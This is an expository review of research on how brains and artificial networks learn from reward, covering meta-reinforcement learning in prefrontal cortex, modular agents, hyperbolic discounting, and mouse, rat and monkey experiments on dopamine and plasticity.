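Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026), in *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, limited the planner's memory, whereas most models with two systems let the planner remember every transition in the task. They treat the cortex as the planner and the structures beneath it as the model-free learner. Their simulated animal starts at the base of a branching tree, and its choices lead probabilistically towards one of the tips, where there may be a reward. The planner can store only a few of the transition probabilities and relies on model-free values where it has stored none.

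Farrell and Toyoizumi compared using this memory to store the branches that have led to reward with using it to store the branches nearest the start, whatever they lead to. In a small tree where the planner could store four probabilities, storing the rewarded branches earned more as long as the reward stayed in the same place. When the reward moved after 200 runs, the animal that had stored the nearest branches did better at first, but the one that had stored the rewarded branches overtook it after about 25 runs. If rewards move often, the planner should therefore learn the layout of the world and leave most reward learning to the other system. This might explain why dopamine fibres are sparser in the cortex than in the striatum.

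The evidence is limited to simulations of small trees. The program also resets all model-free values to zero when the reward moves, which makes the change easier than it would be for an animal. A rat would still have its old habits, which might mislead it wherever the planner had stored nothing. Farrell and Toyoizumi propose testing people on trees too large to memorize. People who had learned the general layout should improve their first choice soonest after finding the reward in its new place.

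### Minds made of many agents

Planning and habit are different methods that can serve the same desire, but other theories divide the mind into parts with different goals. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, described the mind as a collection of small processes that he called agents. He did not mean the term literally, since his point was that intelligence can come from parts that have none. When a child builds a tower of blocks, a process named Builder sets off others that find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Another process, Wrecker, tends to knock the tower down. Both belong to a larger process, Play, and Minsky proposed that a lasting conflict among its parts weakens Play against rivals such as hunger. This predicts that a child who is torn between two games will be easily distracted from playing altogether. The theory is hard to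 test because it does not specify how long that should take.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the person across time. In his theory, the value of a reward falls with delay along a hyperbola:

value = A / (1 + kD)

Hyperbolic discounting values a delayed reward at A/(1 + kD), where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay and k sets how steeply the value falls. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have 60 units of pleasure from drinking one evening or 100 from a clear head the next day. Ten days before that evening, drinking is worth 60/11 = 5.5 and a clear head 100/12 = 8.3, so the person plans to stay sober. When the evening comes, drinking is worth 60 and a clear head only 100/2 = 50. The discount factor γ cannot produce this reversal, because it shrinks both values by the same proportion for each day of waiting.

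Ainslie describes the result as bargaining between successive interests. If the person treats tonight as a precedent for the next three nights, the choice is between four evenings, worth 60 + 30 + 20 + 15 = 125, and four mornings, worth 50 + 33 + 25 + 20 = 128, so staying sober becomes the preferred option. The theory predicts that people will be more patient when they see one choice as setting a rule for later ones, and that a single exception can undo the rule. Tonight's drinker and next week's planner never meet, so they can bargain only by predicting or constraining each other. If they are agents, each is the whole person at a particular time, not a part of the brain.

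Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared two versions of a simulated creature that moved around a grid with four resources and had to keep four internal levels, such as water and sugar, near a target of 5. One version had a single network, rewarded for reducing overall need. The other had four smaller networks running at the same time, each rewarded according to one need alone. Each of the four networks gave every possible move a value, and the creature usually made the move with the highest total. If a food network rates left, right and up at 0.8, 0.2 and 0.6, and a water network rates them at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, the creature goes up, although neither network rated that move highest.

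The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, while the four networks did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when the food network controls movement, it takes the creature to places the water network would not have chosen, so each network explores while another pursues its need. Their later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that the modular creature also handled changing worlds and larger numbers of needs better. It suggests that these advantages may be why people have so often described themselves as having several selves.

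One of the 2022 results may owe less to the division into parts than it appears to. Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one internal level at 20. The single network then lost control of the other three levels, while the four networks hardly faltered. But the single network's overall need was

D = √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴)

where each d is a level's distance from its target. With one distance stuck at 15, bringing another from 1 down to 0 reduces D by only about 0.002. If the other distances were all zero, the same improvement would reduce it by 1. If the fixed level stayed in the formula, the single network lost most of its reward signal, while the separate rewards of the other networks did not change. A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

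The word "agent" comes closest to its literal meaning in this model. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the model's four networks as sub-agents that compete to choose actions. The competition is only an addition of numbers, and no network moves the creature by itself. But each network has its own reward and its own action values, and the standard form of this learning rule estimates those values as if that network alone would choose every later action. If an experimenter deleted the other three, the remaining network could steer the creature to its own resource, while the other needs went unmet.

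## The theory that prefrontal cortex learns its own learning algorithm

The term "learning to learn" comes from Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment. Harlow presented a monkey with two unfamiliar objects, one covering a well with food in it and the other covering an empty well, and the monkey chose one on each trial. The food stayed under the same object for six trials, but the objects switched sides at random. Then the experimenters brought out two new objects and the monkey had to start again.

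A monkey can only guess on its first trial with a new pair of objects, so the second trial shows how much it learns from a single outcome. Medin (1972), in *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys*, reports that Harlow's monkeys got 52 percent of second trials right on their first eight problems and over 90 percent on the last 112 of 344. The monkeys had learned to choose an object again if it had hidden food and to switch if it had not. The problems did not share a solution, such as a colour that always marked the right object. Getting used to the apparatus does not explain the improvement either, because monkeys in such experiments usually practise moving objects for food beforehand.

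Monkeys seem to need practice on varied problems to get better at learning new ones. Medin describes monkeys that had 2,000 trials with the same six pairs and then learned new pairs no better than monkeys without that training. In another experiment, monkeys practised with only four objects, but in all 12 combinations of a right and a wrong object. They then solved new pairs very well from the start.

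Monkeys can also learn to avoid the object that just hid food, if the food always moves to a new object on the next trial. The update rule V ← V + αδ cannot easily explain this, because under that rule food raises the value of the chosen object and should make the monkey choose it again. These monkeys had learned from earlier problems how a reward should affect their next choice. Medin, however, doubts that they abstracted a rule. He suggests that the expectation of reward works as a cue, and that monkeys generalize this cue from one problem to the next.

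### One learning system training another

Dopamine appears to drive learning at synapses, but recordings from the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, suggest that learning from reward happens there too. Its neurons carry the last choice, the last reward, the updated values of the options and the coming choice. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick, with five colleagues at DeepMind, proposed in 2018 that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second learning system. Their theory rests on three assumptions:

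- The prefrontal cortex and the parts of the striatum and thalamus connected to it form a recurrent network, meaning that activity feeds back into the network and can carry information from one moment to the next.
- Dopamine signals reward prediction errors, which gradually adjust the connections in this network.
- The animal faces many related tasks instead of a single one.

Other researchers had already proposed each of these. The new claim is that the three together are enough to produce a second, faster reinforcement-learning procedure that runs in the network's activity.

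To test the claim, Wang and colleagues simulated the prefrontal network with 48 artificial units in most of their experiments. At each step t the network receives an observation o, its own last action a and the last reward r. These inputs combine with the activity h left over from the previous step:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t), a(t−1), r(t−1); θ)

Here θ stands for the strengths of all the connections, or weights. The new activity determines two outputs, a probability for each possible action and an estimate v of the reward to come. Training goes as follows:

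1. The program draws a task from the family, for example two levers with new odds of paying, and resets the network's activity to a starting pattern.
2. The network receives its inputs, updates its activity and chooses an action, and the task returns a reward.
3. Step 2 repeats for the rest of the episode, which is one run of the task.
4. The program compares the rewards that followed each action with the network's estimate. It then changes the weights slightly, so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely and the estimates become more accurate.
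5. The program draws a new task and starts again, typically for thousands of episodes.

Step 2 is the inner loop, which can run without any change in the weights. The outer loop is the whole cycle. In step 4, the change that makes good actions more likely is:

change in θ = α × δ × ∇ log π(a)

The error δ is the discounted sum of later rewards minus the estimate v, and π(a) is the probability the network gave to the action it took. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction of weight change that makes that action more probable. A further term favours varied choices, which keeps the network from settling on one action too early.

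The simulations match the brain only loosely here. The program computes a separate correction for every weight by tracing that weight's effects through 100 to 300 steps, but a burst of dopamine carries no separate correction for each connection. The simulations can therefore show what training by reward prediction errors can produce, but not that dopamine could train the brain this way.

### Learning with frozen weights

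The key test was the two-lever problem, known as a two-armed bandit. After training the network on many pairs of levers, Wang and colleagues froze its weights and gave it pairs with new odds. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, taking longer when the odds were close (60 and 40 percent) than when they were far apart (75 and 25 percent). Over 100 pulls, it lost about as little reward to bad choices as standard algorithms designed for the problem.

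The outer loop could not have produced this improvement, because the weights were frozen. Only the activity h changed from pull to pull. Training had produced weights that made the network track past rewards in this activity and use them to make better choices.

The inner procedure also depends on the tasks used in training. In one version, the two levers' odds always added up to 1, so a good left lever implied a bad right one. Suppose a learner starts out treating every level of the odds as equally likely, pulls the left lever once and wins. The best estimates are then:

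| Training family | Left lever | Right lever |
|---|---|---|
| Independent odds | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Odds that add up to 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The ordinary update rule would miss the second row's information about the right lever, which the learner did not pull. The network trained on linked levers found the better lever faster than the network trained on independent ones. Its activity was also simpler, lying roughly along one line from "left is much better" to "right is much better". This specialization could be harmful if both levers often gave rewards, because after a few wins on one, the network might treat the other as bad and never find out which was better.

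### Comparing the network with animals and people

In the simplest comparison, Wang and colleagues gave their network a task from experiments with monkeys, in which a target becomes more likely to give a reward the longer the monkey goes without choosing it. The network divided its choices between the targets much as the monkeys had, and its units carried the same information as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons. It also handled reward probabilities from ranges that Wang and colleagues had left out of training, so it had not just memorized a response to each set of probabilities.

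In another simulation, where the odds changed, the network learned faster when they were volatile, as people had in Behrens and colleagues' experiment. It did so even with its weights frozen. About 37 percent of its units tracked the volatility. Suppressing the two units that tracked it most closely lowered the network's learning rate, which is good evidence that they helped set it. Nobody had built a rule for adjusting the learning rate into the network, so it must have acquired one in training.

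Wang and colleagues emphasize that the network's learning rates in this task were orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the training rate scales changes in connection weights, while the inner rate comes from fitting V ← V + αδ to the network's choices. The network still learned when its weights were frozen, which is stronger evidence that the inner procedure is separate from the training procedure.

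The theory also accounts for dopamine signals that reflect values an animal has inferred but not yet experienced. In an experiment by Ethan Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, one of two targets gave a monkey juice and the other gave nothing, and the two sometimes switched roles. When the left target first failed to give juice, a simple learner would lower its value and leave the right target's value at zero, but the monkeys' dopamine neurons responded more strongly the next time the right target appeared. In the theory, the prefrontal network supplies the value used in the prediction error, and a network trained on such switches raises its estimate for one target as soon as the other fails to give juice. The simulated prediction errors showed this effect, but they were about as large for inferred changes as for experienced ones, whereas in the monkeys' dopamine neurons the inferred effect was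 smaller.

On the two-step task, where planners and habit learners respond differently to a reward that follows an unlikely transition, the frozen network behaved like a planner even though its training was model-free. A model-based learner's prediction errors accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the network's errors, and a model-free learner's errors explained almost no additional variation. These figures come from one of eight trained networks, though its choices resembled those of the other seven. The network behaved more like rats, which typically look like planners on this version of the task, than like Daw and colleagues' human participants, who mixed the two methods.

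### Harlow's task on a screen

In their version of Harlow's experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the objects with photographs on a simulated screen. A larger network with 256 units received the raw image and chose a picture by turning its gaze to it. The test used 1,000 pictures that had never appeared in training. With their weights frozen, the networks chose at chance on the first trial and were nearly always right from the second, like Harlow's monkeys at the end of their training. The networks' curves from earlier stages of training also looked like the monkeys' curves.

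However, those curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached top performance, and they leave out the early period in which the networks were still learning to look at the screen. After that period, the successful networks needed a median of 4,875 episodes to go from just above chance to their best performance, and one needed 82,760, while the monkeys needed a few hundred problems. The simulation therefore reproduces the shape of the monkeys' improvement but not its pace. This difference does not refute the theory, because a monkey starts with a brain that evolution and earlier experience have already shaped.

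The monkeys also remembered more than the network could. Medin cites experiments in which monkeys recalled the right object almost perfectly a day after as few as six trials, though Harlow had earlier doubted that his monkeys would still know the answers to old problems. The network's activity resets at the start of every problem and its weights are frozen, so it keeps nothing from the last one. A monkey can hardly hold dozens of objects in ongoing activity overnight, so some other store, probably in its synapses, must have recorded them within six trials. Prefrontal activity could still have guided the choices within each problem while another system made the lasting record. Wang and colleagues leave open how their mechanism would interact with memory for particular events.

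### Dopamine as a message

Dopamine might have a second role in this theory. The network needs information about recent rewards, which could come from the taste of juice or from dopamine itself. Wang and colleagues built a version that received the prediction error as an input instead of the reward, and it behaved much like the original network.

They then used this version to simulate an experiment by Colin Stopper and colleagues. Rats had chosen between a lever that always gave a small reward and a risky one that sometimes gave a large reward. Blocking dopamine when the risky lever gave its reward made the rats choose it less often. In the simulation, the large reward was 4 and the small one was 1, and the researchers subtracted 4 from the error signal whenever the risky lever gave its reward. The network also came to choose the risky lever less often, even though its weights were frozen.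 Stopper's result therefore doesn't prove that dopamine was changing synapses at the time, since the rats may have responded to a false signal about how much reward they had received.

This explanation does not easily fit every such experiment. Steinberg and colleagues' rats still behaved differently a day after the last stimulation, which is a long time for neural activity to hold information. DeepMind says in its summary of the theory that dopamine directly encodes model-based information that the prefrontal cortex uses. That is only a possibility, because in most of the simulations the network received the plain reward and still learned.

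### What the theory predicts

Wang and colleagues propose several ways to test the theory in animals:

- Disrupting brief dopamine signals while an animal first learns a task like the two-step task should interfere with the development of model-based control.
- Damaging or silencing the prefrontal cortex, or the parts of the striatum connected to it, should remove the model-based component of dopamine prediction errors.
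- The patterns of activity in the simulated network should help to predict neural activity in animals doing the same task.

Under the theory, brief dopamine signals should also change synapses in the prefrontal network slowly, over much longer than a few seconds. If a single dopamine burst could alter those synapses before the next choice, synaptic change could explain the fast learning, and the theory would have less need for a second learning procedure.

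The first prediction distinguishes the theory most clearly from its rivals, because if the brain has a planning system that develops independently of dopamine, disrupting dopamine early in training should leave planning mostly intact. The second is less distinctive because it also follows from any theory in which the prefrontal cortex helps compute expected reward.

### Whether the result is surprising

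Some readers took the simulations as evidence that trained networks tend to develop internal search, meaning that they consider possible actions and compare the outcomes. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the result follows from basic reinforcement-learning theory. The player cannot see which lever is better, so any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, and reinforcement learning usually finds a good policy for a simple problem. He concluded that people should already have expected the trained network to use past rewards, so seeing it do so should not change their views.

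Very little memory is enough to produce behaviour that looks like learning. If one lever gives a reward on 75 percent of pulls and the other on 25 percent, a player that ignores the past gets 0.5 rewards per pull on average. A player that stays after a win and switches after a loss is on the better lever three quarters of the time and gets 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. In Harlow's task, the same rule applied to objects gives a perfect score from the second trial on, even though the player doesn't consider alternatives or predict consequences.

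Shah accepts that the network learns through its activity and that it is reasonable to call this a second learning algorithm. He denies that the finding is news, or that good behaviour can show whether a network searches. His argument assumes that training succeeds, but 36 of the 50 networks in Harlow's task fell short of top performance. He acknowledges that training can fail, though he thinks success on a problem as simple as choosing between two levers is unsurprising.

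The objection is less damaging to the theory of the brain than it first appears. If almost any recurrent network trained by reward on varied tasks will learn in its activity, then a brain that meets Wang and colleagues' three assumptions should do so too, whatever the details of the simulation. Whether the brain meets them is still an open question, and answering it requires experiments on animals.

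Defenders of the simulations reply that such networks do something more specific than depend on the past. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, credit Pedro Ortega and colleagues (2019) with the theoretical argument. Training over a family of tasks pushes a network towards the choices of an ideal learner that uses Bayes' rule to work out which task it faces:

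P(task | history) ∝ P(task) × P(history | task)

The first term on the right is how common each task was in training, so the training family is the learner's prior belief. With independent levers and all odds equally common, the ideal learner needs only the number of wins and losses on each lever, not their order. After three wins and one loss on a lever, its estimate of the probability that the lever wins next is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67. The switch-after-a-loss rule does not keep these counts, so a network that plays nearly as well as the ideal learner must be storing something like them.

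In 2020 Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues found that trained networks chose almost as well as the ideal learner on lever problems. But the networks' activity did not match the ideal learner's beliefs exactly, probably because several patterns of activity stood for the same belief. Kuo and colleagues warn that even an untrained recurrent network keeps such a full trace of its inputs that a powerful enough decoder can recover the ideal beliefs from it. Decoding a belief from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network computed it or uses it. Suppressing the volatility units gave better evidence, because it changed how the network learned.

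The Bayesian reply answers the suggestion that these networks follow only a crude rule, but it does not refute Shah's point about search. The theory specifies which facts about the past a good player must remember, and a player could meet that requirement without searching, by looking up the best lever for each set of counts in a table. The two-step result cannot settle the matter either. One of the two second-stage states usually gave a reward 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so a network could remember which state was currently better and have a fixed response to each case.

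Wang and colleagues recognized this and built a harder test. The network had to move through 32 linked locations, whose layout stayed the same while the rewards changed. One location gave 5 points, ten gave 1 point and 21 took 1 point away. Each episode began with a new arrangement of these rewards, out of more than a billion possible ones. The network had five steps to process the arrangement before making five moves. On arrangements that had not appeared in training, it scored close to the maximum and beat a program that headed straight for the largest reward. Its estimate of the coming reward also became more accurate during the five processing steps. This is much better evidence of planning than the lever problems provide, since the network could not have stored an answer for each arrangement. The test still does not identify the procedure the network used, and the analysis covered only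 one trained network.

### Learning to predict more than reward

The outer loop in Wang and colleagues' simulations trains the network only through reward. Kuo and colleagues tested whether a network learns a better summary of the past if it also has to predict what it will observe. They split the network into two parts. The first compresses the history into a summary and is trained only to make that summary predict the next observation and reward. The second uses the summary to choose actions and learns from reward. For comparison, they trained a network with the same layers by reward alone.

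One of the tasks has two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. The player loses 100 points for opening the tiger's door, gains 10 for finding the treasure, and can give up 1 point to listen for the tiger. If listening gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, opening the safer-looking door after one report yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average. After two reports that agree, the player can be 94 percent sure which door is safe, and opening it yields about +3.5 points on average. A good player therefore has to keep track of how sure it is, as well as which door looks better.

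Both networks came close to the best possible score on ordinary lever problems and on the easier tiger problems. In the hardest tiger problem, where the tiger moved and listening was less reliable, only the predicting network did. The gap was especially clear in a task with 11 levers. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid little, but the size of its payout revealed which lever paid 5. The network trained by reward alone learned to pull the eleventh lever first but, unlike the predicting network, did not consistently use what it revealed.

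To compare the networks' summaries with the ideal learner's beliefs, Kuo and colleagues trained one program to translate the summaries into the beliefs and another to translate the beliefs into the summaries. A summary counts as equivalent only if both translations work, so an overly detailed record of the past would fail. The predicting network's summaries came closer to equivalence in every type of task, even where both networks scored equally well. They also transferred better. After the networks trained on a moving tiger with 70 percent reliable listening, the reliability was raised to 80 percent. The predicting network then averaged about −16 points, near the best possible score, while the other network averaged about −26.

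Training the summary on reward as well did not improve it overall, so most of the benefit came from prediction. If the same is true in the brain, Wang and colleagues' second assumption is too narrow, and the prefrontal network would need a teaching signal for events that bring no reward. Costa and colleagues found a possible signal of this kind in rats, whose dopamine responded to unexpected neutral sounds. However, Kuo and colleagues did not compare their model with animal recordings, and they chose small tasks for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs exactly.

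## Experiments testing the prefrontal theory in animals

DeepMind's theory places slow learning in the synapses of the prefrontal network and fast learning in its activity, so an experimenter should be able to disrupt one and spare the other. Blocking changes in prefrontal synapses should make an animal improve less over weeks of training. Once the animal is trained, the same block should not affect its learning from one trial to the next, but silencing the prefrontal neurons should.

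### Blocking plasticity in orbitofrontal cortex

Hattori and colleagues tested these predictions in mice on the two-spout task. They targeted the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex that carries value signals and has two-way connections with dopamine neurons. They used a virus to make neurons there produce a protein that blue light activates to inhibit CaMKII, an enzyme synapses need to strengthen. Inhibiting CaMKII prevents new strengthening without undoing earlier strengthening, so it should not erase what a mouse already knows.

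In each of 30 sessions, the light came on for three seconds after every choice. Five mice had the inhibitor, and five controls from the same litters got the light without it. The trainer did not know which group each mouse was in. The two groups performed similarly for the first five days. After that, the treated mice chose the better spout less often, gave recent rewards less weight and took longer to settle on a consistent way of using them.

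Damage to the neurons does not seem to explain the delay. The treated mice engaged with the task as readily as the controls, and orbitofrontal neurons fired normally after 30 sessions of light, though that check compared only one treated mouse with one control. A habit from earlier training does not explain it either. For about two weeks before the main task, the experimenters rewarded the mice only for switching sides, and the block might have slowed the unlearning of this habit. But the two groups did not differ detectably in how much their past choices, as opposed to past rewards, influenced their next choice.

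The block delayed the slow learning without abolishing it. Other brain areas may have contributed, or the inhibitor may not have blocked all plasticity. *Dissecting the molecular triggers of early and late long-term potentiation* reports that in hippocampal slices the same inhibitor stopped synapses from strengthening within 20 minutes, but that early and late strengthening can occur separately. However, when Hattori and colleagues used the inhibitor in the motor cortex, it reduced the growth of synapses over about two weeks of training.

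To test the fast learning, they trained another five mice to a stable level of performance and then used the inhibitor on alternate days, ten days with it and ten without. The inhibitor made no detectable difference to how well the mice chose or how much weight they gave to past rewards.

In six trained mice, the experimenters silenced the orbitofrontal cortex on about 13 percent of trials by using light to excite its inhibitory neurons from shortly after one choice until the next. On those trials, the mice largely stopped using past rewards. Each mouse instead fell back on a preference for one side that drifted slowly over days, so its choices did not become more random.

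### Where the running tally might be

On trials after a silenced one, the mice again used past rewards almost as usual. If a running tally of rewards existed only in orbitofrontal activity, several seconds of silence should have erased it. Unless the silencing was incomplete, some other part of the brain must have kept the tally, either in activity or in synapses. The orbitofrontal cortex would then use this tally to guide choice. Hattori and colleagues likewise suggest that other regions help to maintain and update values. Their experiments show that fast learning depends on orbitofrontal activity but not on CaMKII-dependent plasticity there, though they do not show that all of the learning takes place in the orbitofrontal cortex.

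The inhibitor also leaves some brief synaptic changes intact, including facilitation, in which a synapse strengthens briefly after being active. Le Moing, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Mice with impaired synaptic facilitation exhibit deficits in cognitive flexibility*, studied mice without a gene that many synapses need for facilitation. These mice learned fixed reward rules as well as normal mice did, but they learned changing rules less well and repeated old choices more often. The mutation was not confined to the prefrontal cortex, so the result cannot show where in the brain facilitation matters. It suggests that fast learning may rely partly on brief changes in connections, which would make activity and plasticity harder to distinguish.

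The mice and the model networks differed in their value signals as well as in the networks' tendency to alternate between spouts. In the networks, the signal for the difference in value between left and right grew during training, and the stronger it was, the more the networks relied on past rewards. The mice's orbitofrontal neurons also carried this signal, but it did not grow reliably or track how much the mice relied on past rewards. The signals that did both in the mice were the value of the side they had just chosen and the combined value of both sides.

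### Fast learning that fades

Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, found a similar pattern in the basolateral amygdala, a region outside the prefrontal cortex where synapses change as animals learn about rewards and threats. Mice smelled two odours, only one of which came before water, and licked early when they expected water to follow. In the stable version of the task, the same odour always came before water. In the dynamic version, which the mice practised for 12 days, the odours switched roles halfway through every session.

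Practice made the mice learn much faster. When an odour started to predict water, the time constant of the change in licking (roughly, the number of trials needed for two thirds of the change) was about 80 trials in mice new to the task and 2.4 in expert mice, which had been trained on reversals. But the experts also forgot quickly. After a five-minute pause they no longer distinguished the odours, whereas mice trained on the stable version still did after eight days. The odours kept their meanings from the end of one session to the start of the next, so remembering them would have helped the experts. This forgetting would be expected if ongoing activity held the information.

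A drug that blocks CaMKII in the amygdala impaired learning on the first day of the stable task but had no effect on reversals in expert animals. Silencing the amygdala while the odour was present impaired performance on both versions of the task. Disrupting its activity before the odour arrived mainly impaired fast updating. This last result is better evidence that activity carries information from one trial to the next.

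Lee and colleagues also trained artificial networks without freezing their connections. These networks could have kept adapting by changing their connections, but over repeated reversals they came to rely on their activity instead. When the researchers then switched off the connection changes, the networks could still follow a reversal.

These results support the general idea that one learning process builds another, but they do not specifically implicate the prefrontal cortex. The drug tests compared first-day learning with expert reversals, so they also do not show whether amygdala plasticity makes the mice faster over the 12 days.

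### A learned rule in the rat's prefrontal activity

If training builds a new learning procedure, prefrontal activity should come to respond differently to the same reward. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* (Sun, Comrie and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four rats. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each with two reward ports. For a week or two, the chance of reward at a port did not depend on how often the rat had visited it. Then the experimenters introduced a depletion rule. Alternating between a patch's two ports lowered the chance of reward there, and moving to another patch restored it.

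Each rat did about 9,500 trials under the new rule. On the first day, the rats typically stayed in a patch until the rewards ran out. Within a week, they had learned to leave the best patch, visit a poorer one briefly and return, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. Sun and colleagues fitted a model in which a factor of 1 means that a rat expects no depletion. The factor started near 1 and fell close to the true value of 0.8.

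During all this, probes recorded from 70 to 500 neurons at a time in the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner side of the frontal lobes. From this activity Sun and colleagues could estimate the "switch value", or how attractive it was to leave the current patch for the best alternative. Two things changed with training:

- When a rat re-entered a patch it had left, the switch value for that patch fell much further below its level at departure than it had early on. This happened before the rat found out whether it would get a reward, as if the activity already reflected the patch's recovery. The effect appeared in three of the four rats.
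- Early in training, a reward lowered the switch value. Late in training, the switch value rose after the first visit to a patch even when the rat got a reward there, which makes sense if staying will deplete the patch.

The second change is hard to explain as an adjustment of the learning rate, because a reward at least as large as expected cannot lower the value of the patch that gave it at any positive rate. The rats had changed how a reward affected their expectations, as had the monkeys that learned to avoid an object that had just hidden food. Wild rats also use up their food sources, so an inherited readiness to learn about depletion may still have helped.

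Sun and colleagues recorded activity but did not block plasticity or silence neurons. Their results are consistent with the theory, but they do not show that prefrontal synapses store the rule or that the rats needed prefrontal activity to follow it.

### Rewards that work without dopamine

In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) provide evidence that the tally of rewards is not stored in the striatum by dopamine changing synapses there after each outcome. The striatum would be an obvious candidate if the tally lay in synapses outside the prefrontal cortex. They trained mice on a version of the two-step task. A mouse chose left or right. One choice led to an upper port 80 percent of the time and otherwise to a lower port, and the other choice did the reverse. In some stretches, one port gave water on 80 percent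 of visits and the other on 20 percent, and these odds switched from time to time. In other stretches, both ports gave water half the time.

A reward after a common transition made the mice more likely to repeat their first choice, and a reward after a rare transition made them more likely to switch. Their dopamine signals showed that they had also learned how the ports were linked. After a reward at the upper port, the dopamine response was smaller if the next trial led to the lower port. A learner that stored a separate value for each port would have left the lower port's value unchanged.

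Blanco-Pozo and colleagues then activated dopamine neurons in seven mice on a quarter of trials. Activation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it. Activation at the outcome, when natural dopamine responses were largest, had no detectable effect on the next choice. Inhibiting the neurons at the outcome in another seven mice also had no detectable effect. The data were about 21 times more likely if activation at the outcome had no effect than if it acted like a reward, and the corresponding figure for inhibition was about 16.

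The mice's behavior showed that the light did work. They would poke a port to have their dopamine neurons activated, and in a simpler task they avoided choices that had been followed by inhibition. Activation at the outcome also made them start the next trial sooner. However, the light targeted only the ventral tegmental area, one of the midbrain's groups of dopamine neurons, so dopamine from elsewhere might still contribute.

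If dopamine at the outcome updated a stored value for each port, extra dopamine at the upper port should have made the mice favour the side that usually leads there. It did not, so the reward must have changed their next choice in another way. One possibility is activity-based learning, in which a drop of water is evidence about which port is currently good and the network's activity carries that evidence to the next trial. The result also counts against DeepMind's suggestion that dopamine might carry information about recent rewards to the network, since false dopamine signals should then have altered the next choice.

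### Training by reward or by prediction

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues accept DeepMind's division between slow plasticity and fast activity but disagree about what drives the plasticity. In DeepMind's theory, reward prediction errors train a single network that includes parts of the striatum. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues instead modeled two separate networks. The first, a recurrent network, represents the cortex and learns to predict the next observation from past observations and actions. The second represents the basal ganglia, which include the striatum. It receives the first network's activity and learns from reward prediction errors which actions to take.

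The cortical network has to predict whether a port will give water. To do this well, it must keep track of which port has been giving water more often lately, even though it isn't rewarded for doing so. The basal ganglia network then learns to go left when the cortical activity indicates one port and right when it indicates the other. After training, the researchers froze all the connections, and the model still adjusted its choices as the odds changed.

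The model also explains why the timing of the dopamine mattered. To imitate the light's effect on dopamine, the researchers let a false prediction error change the connections in the basal ganglia network. An error after a left choice strengthens going left, while one after a poke at the upper port strengthens poking that port when it is lit, which doesn't affect the next choice between left and right.

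The first version of the model differed from the mice in one respect. The mice learned much more from getting water than from not getting it, while the model learned about equally from both. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced the difference by giving the cortical network no input at moments without reward. This fix is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the data.

The experiment does not show that prediction trains the cortex. The researchers manipulated dopamine only in mice that were already trained, and they did not record from the cortex. Training by reward might have produced the same abilities. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) found that networks trained by reward can develop something like beliefs about hidden states. In Kuo and colleagues' comparison, networks trained by reward alone scored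 as well on easy problems as those that also learned to predict.

Similar activity in brains and networks cannot settle the question either. Kim, Chow and Averbeck (2025), in *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex and recurrent neural networks*, analysed recordings from two monkeys whose better option changed once in each block of 80 trials. One pattern of prefrontal activity tracked how likely it was that the change had happened:

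x(next trial) = x(this trial) + shift

The shift was usually upward after a trial without reward and downward after a reward. Kim and colleagues found much the same pattern in artificial networks that they had trained to copy the choices of an ideal learner, with a few trials' delay. This training used neither reward nor prediction of observations. The researchers note that networks trained by reinforcement learning show a similar gradual shift from trial to trial.

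A better test would suppress dopamine signals throughout training while recording from the prefrontal cortex. Under both accounts, the animal should choose badly. If reward prediction errors train the cortex, its activity should also fail to track which port is good. If prediction trains it, its activity should still track the good port, provided the animal visits both ports often enough to learn about them.

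### Regions, species and missing experiments

Only the mouse experiments disrupted both plasticity and activity in the same region:

| Region | Animal | Effect of blocking plasticity | Effect of silencing activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbitofrontal cortex | Mouse | Slower improvement over weeks; none detected in experts | Past rewards largely stop guiding choice |
| Basolateral amygdala | Mouse | Worse first learning; none detected on expert reversals | Worse performance on stable and reversing odours |
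| Medial prefrontal cortex | Rat | Not tested by Sun and colleagues | Not tested by Sun and colleagues |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | Monkey | Not tested by Kim and colleagues | Not tested by Kim and colleagues |

The theory's prediction that the simulated networks would resemble animal brains is fairly well supported. In addition to the rat and monkey recordings, *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) reports that a network based on the theory reproduced activity in the orbitofrontal cortex of macaques making simple choices. But Kim and colleagues' networks show that such a resemblance is only weak evidence for any particular account of training.

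None of these experiments disrupted dopamine while an animal first learned a two-step task, or silenced the prefrontal cortex to see whether inferred values disappear from dopamine signals. The second experiment would need to silence other regions too, because *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that mice also depend on the hippocampus to infer which option is currently good.

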